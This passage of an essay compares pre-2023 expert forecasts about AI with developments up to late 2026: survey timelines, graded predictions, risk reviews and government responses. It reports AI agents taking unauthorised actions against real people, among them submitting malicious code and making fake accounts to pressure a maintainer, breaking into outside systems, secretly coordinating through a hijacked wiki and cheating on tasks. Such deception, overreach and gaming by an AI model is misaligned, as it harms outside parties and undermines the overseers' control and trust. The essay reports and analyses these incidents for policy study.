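Enthusiasts also made mistakes. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known public predictions and has graded five, four of them as wrong. One of the four was a 2016 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that AI would make radiologists obsolete within about five years. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, so its tally is a poor guide to the accuracy of less prominent forecasters. But an official who had taken Hinton's advice in 2016 and stopped training radiologists would have caused a shortage of them.

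Researchers changed their minds quickly after the release of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues repeated their survey in late 2023 and found that the date by which respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2060 to 2047 in a year. It had moved by only one year in the previous six. The equivalent date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Grace and colleagues had widened the survey from two conferences to six, but found no sign that this explained the change.

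The dates for specific tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, researchers gave earlier dates for 21 and later dates for 11, and the average change was one year. Respondents evidently expected human-level AI much sooner, but their expectations of what AI would do in the near term had changed little. A date that can move by 13 years in one year was never a firm basis for policy, though officials already had reason to suspect this because question wording affected the answers.

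Todd compared forecasts from 2024 and 2025 with what followed. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

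These forecasts came too late to test what experts told governments before 2023, but they do matter for whom to trust next. Todd's results are a reason for officials to be suspicious of forecasts of slow progress on well-defined technical problems, but a much weaker reason to expect sudden changes in the economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026.

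The fastest well-known forecast overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over its own development and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped to write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

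The sceptics may still turn out to be right about timing, because the periods they named have not ended. The White House report's two decades run until 2036, and most of the people in the committee room where Nick Jennings spoke about their lifetimes will live longer than that. In December 2026 no machine met the 2016 survey's definition of HLMI, which was being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. There is much stronger evidence against the sceptics' reason for their forecast, which was that nobody knew how to get from existing methods to general ones. Developers built the systems of 2026 largely by extending the deep learning of the previous decade.

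### Danger: no catastrophe, but several incidents

The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the sceptics were right about the danger, because those who were worried had not expected one so soon. Toby Ord's one-in-ten risk, spread evenly over the century from 2020, would give the first seven years only about 0.7 per cent. Someone who thought there was no risk would have been certain of seven safe years, and Ord would have been 99.3 per cent sure of them, so their passing favours the sceptic by only 100 to 99.3. Ord actually expected most of the danger to come after AI had caught up with people, which makes these years even weaker evidence against his estimate.

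A better question is whether the systems of 2026 were dangerous and, if not, why. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the risk of misaligned models causing catastrophic harm as low. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought on balance that the rating was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or how Anthropic had trained them. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but asked for no redactions.

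This supports the sceptics' view that AI up to that point could not threaten humanity, but not their arguments that more capable AI would also be safe, such as LeCun's claim that intelligence need not bring an urge to survive. A system that is safe only because its abilities are limited may become less safe as it improves.

Some evidence about how AI systems behave came from accidents. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave a hacking challenge to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and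 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm had resulted, but still called it a serious incident.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, on poor grounds, that its targets were not real people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

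*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four tests in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

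The incidents bear on several arguments that officials could have heard before 2023. The objection that a chess program would never disable its off switch did not apply to the agents of 2026, which could take almost any action available to a person at a computer. Carlsmith had expected developers to build such systems. Mythos 5 also used deception to finish its task, a mild example of what Bostrom had warned about. But AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, and its account describes no agent that resisted being switched off.

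People who agree on these facts describe them very differently. Moody (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, objects that calling the agents "rogue" treats software as a person. He still finds it worrying that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it to exchange messages and imitated one of its administrators. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) say that agents broke loose that same summer, acquired resources and coordinated to cheat on their tasks.

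The companies' response gives some support to the sceptics who expected engineers to deal with problems as they arose. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training to improve safety. But companies did not always notice problems quickly. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026, and the company found it only in August. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months before the public did. The White House's 2016 plan relied on companies to keep the government informed, so it would have been vulnerable to this kind of delay.

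### Who changed their minds

Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio became much more worried in 2023. Hinton left Google that May and told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. One of his reasons was that many copies of a digital model can share what each one learns, which brains cannot do. In July, Bengio told American senators that such AI might be only 5 to 20 years away.

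Hinton had understood the strengths of language models well before this. In a 2018 lecture, quoted in a book extract in Fortune (2026), he said that such a system had "lots of linguistic knowledge, but it wasn't put in by people". He knew how the method worked and still expected a long wait, so it's hard to blame officials of that period for expecting one too.

Hinton's estimates of the danger vary a good deal. *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), quotes him as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50 per cent. He and Bengio both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

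LeCun remained sceptical. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S.", and he argued that language models lacked lasting memory, planning and an understanding of the physical world. Andrew Ng said in October 2023 that some large companies were encouraging fear of extinction to get laws that would hurt their open-source competitors. In June 2023 Oren Etzioni told the *New York Times* that "hypothetical" was too polite a word for talk of existential risk.

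Hinton and Bengio mainly changed their minds about timing, and their concern about danger followed. This is awkward for officials who had taken the sceptics' reassurance to be about danger itself. If an expert is calm only because he thinks a machine is 50 years away, his reassurance no longer holds when he changes that estimate. But across the wider field, opinion on timing moved a long way between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while opinion on danger hardly moved. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, compared with 48 per cent the year before.

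The argument over AI risk was no closer to being settled in 2026. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Franzen, a journalist, was more afraid that people would use AI to oppress and kill one another.

### How governments treat the question now

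Governments changed their language within a year of ChatGPT's release. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also commissioned an international scientific report, chaired by Bengio. According to its first full edition, in January 2025, experts disagreed about whether people might lose control of AI. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This gave ministers much more information about expert opinion than the "current consensus" on timing reported in 2016.

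The American government has been less consistent. Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He was arguing about priorities and did not claim that experts agreed with him. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The "super intelligence" in the accord's title is the administration's current name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Auditors are useful even if the sceptics are right, so the accord is weak evidence of which experts the White House believes.

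The day after the signing, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI". Chris Painter testified that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). The senators could ask about agents that had broken into real companies, whereas British MPs who asked about machines getting out of control in 2016 had used *The Terminator* as their example.

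Officials still depend on companies for access to much of that information. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company released a new model in September without giving it to AISI to test, the first time it had done so. Applying agreed warning signs also still requires judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

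METR's evaluators saw a large amount of confidential material for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They were free to publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it might help competitors. In 2016 an official with enough time could have read most of what the leading researchers knew about their own systems, but by 2026 an official outside the companies had to take the evaluators' word for much of it.
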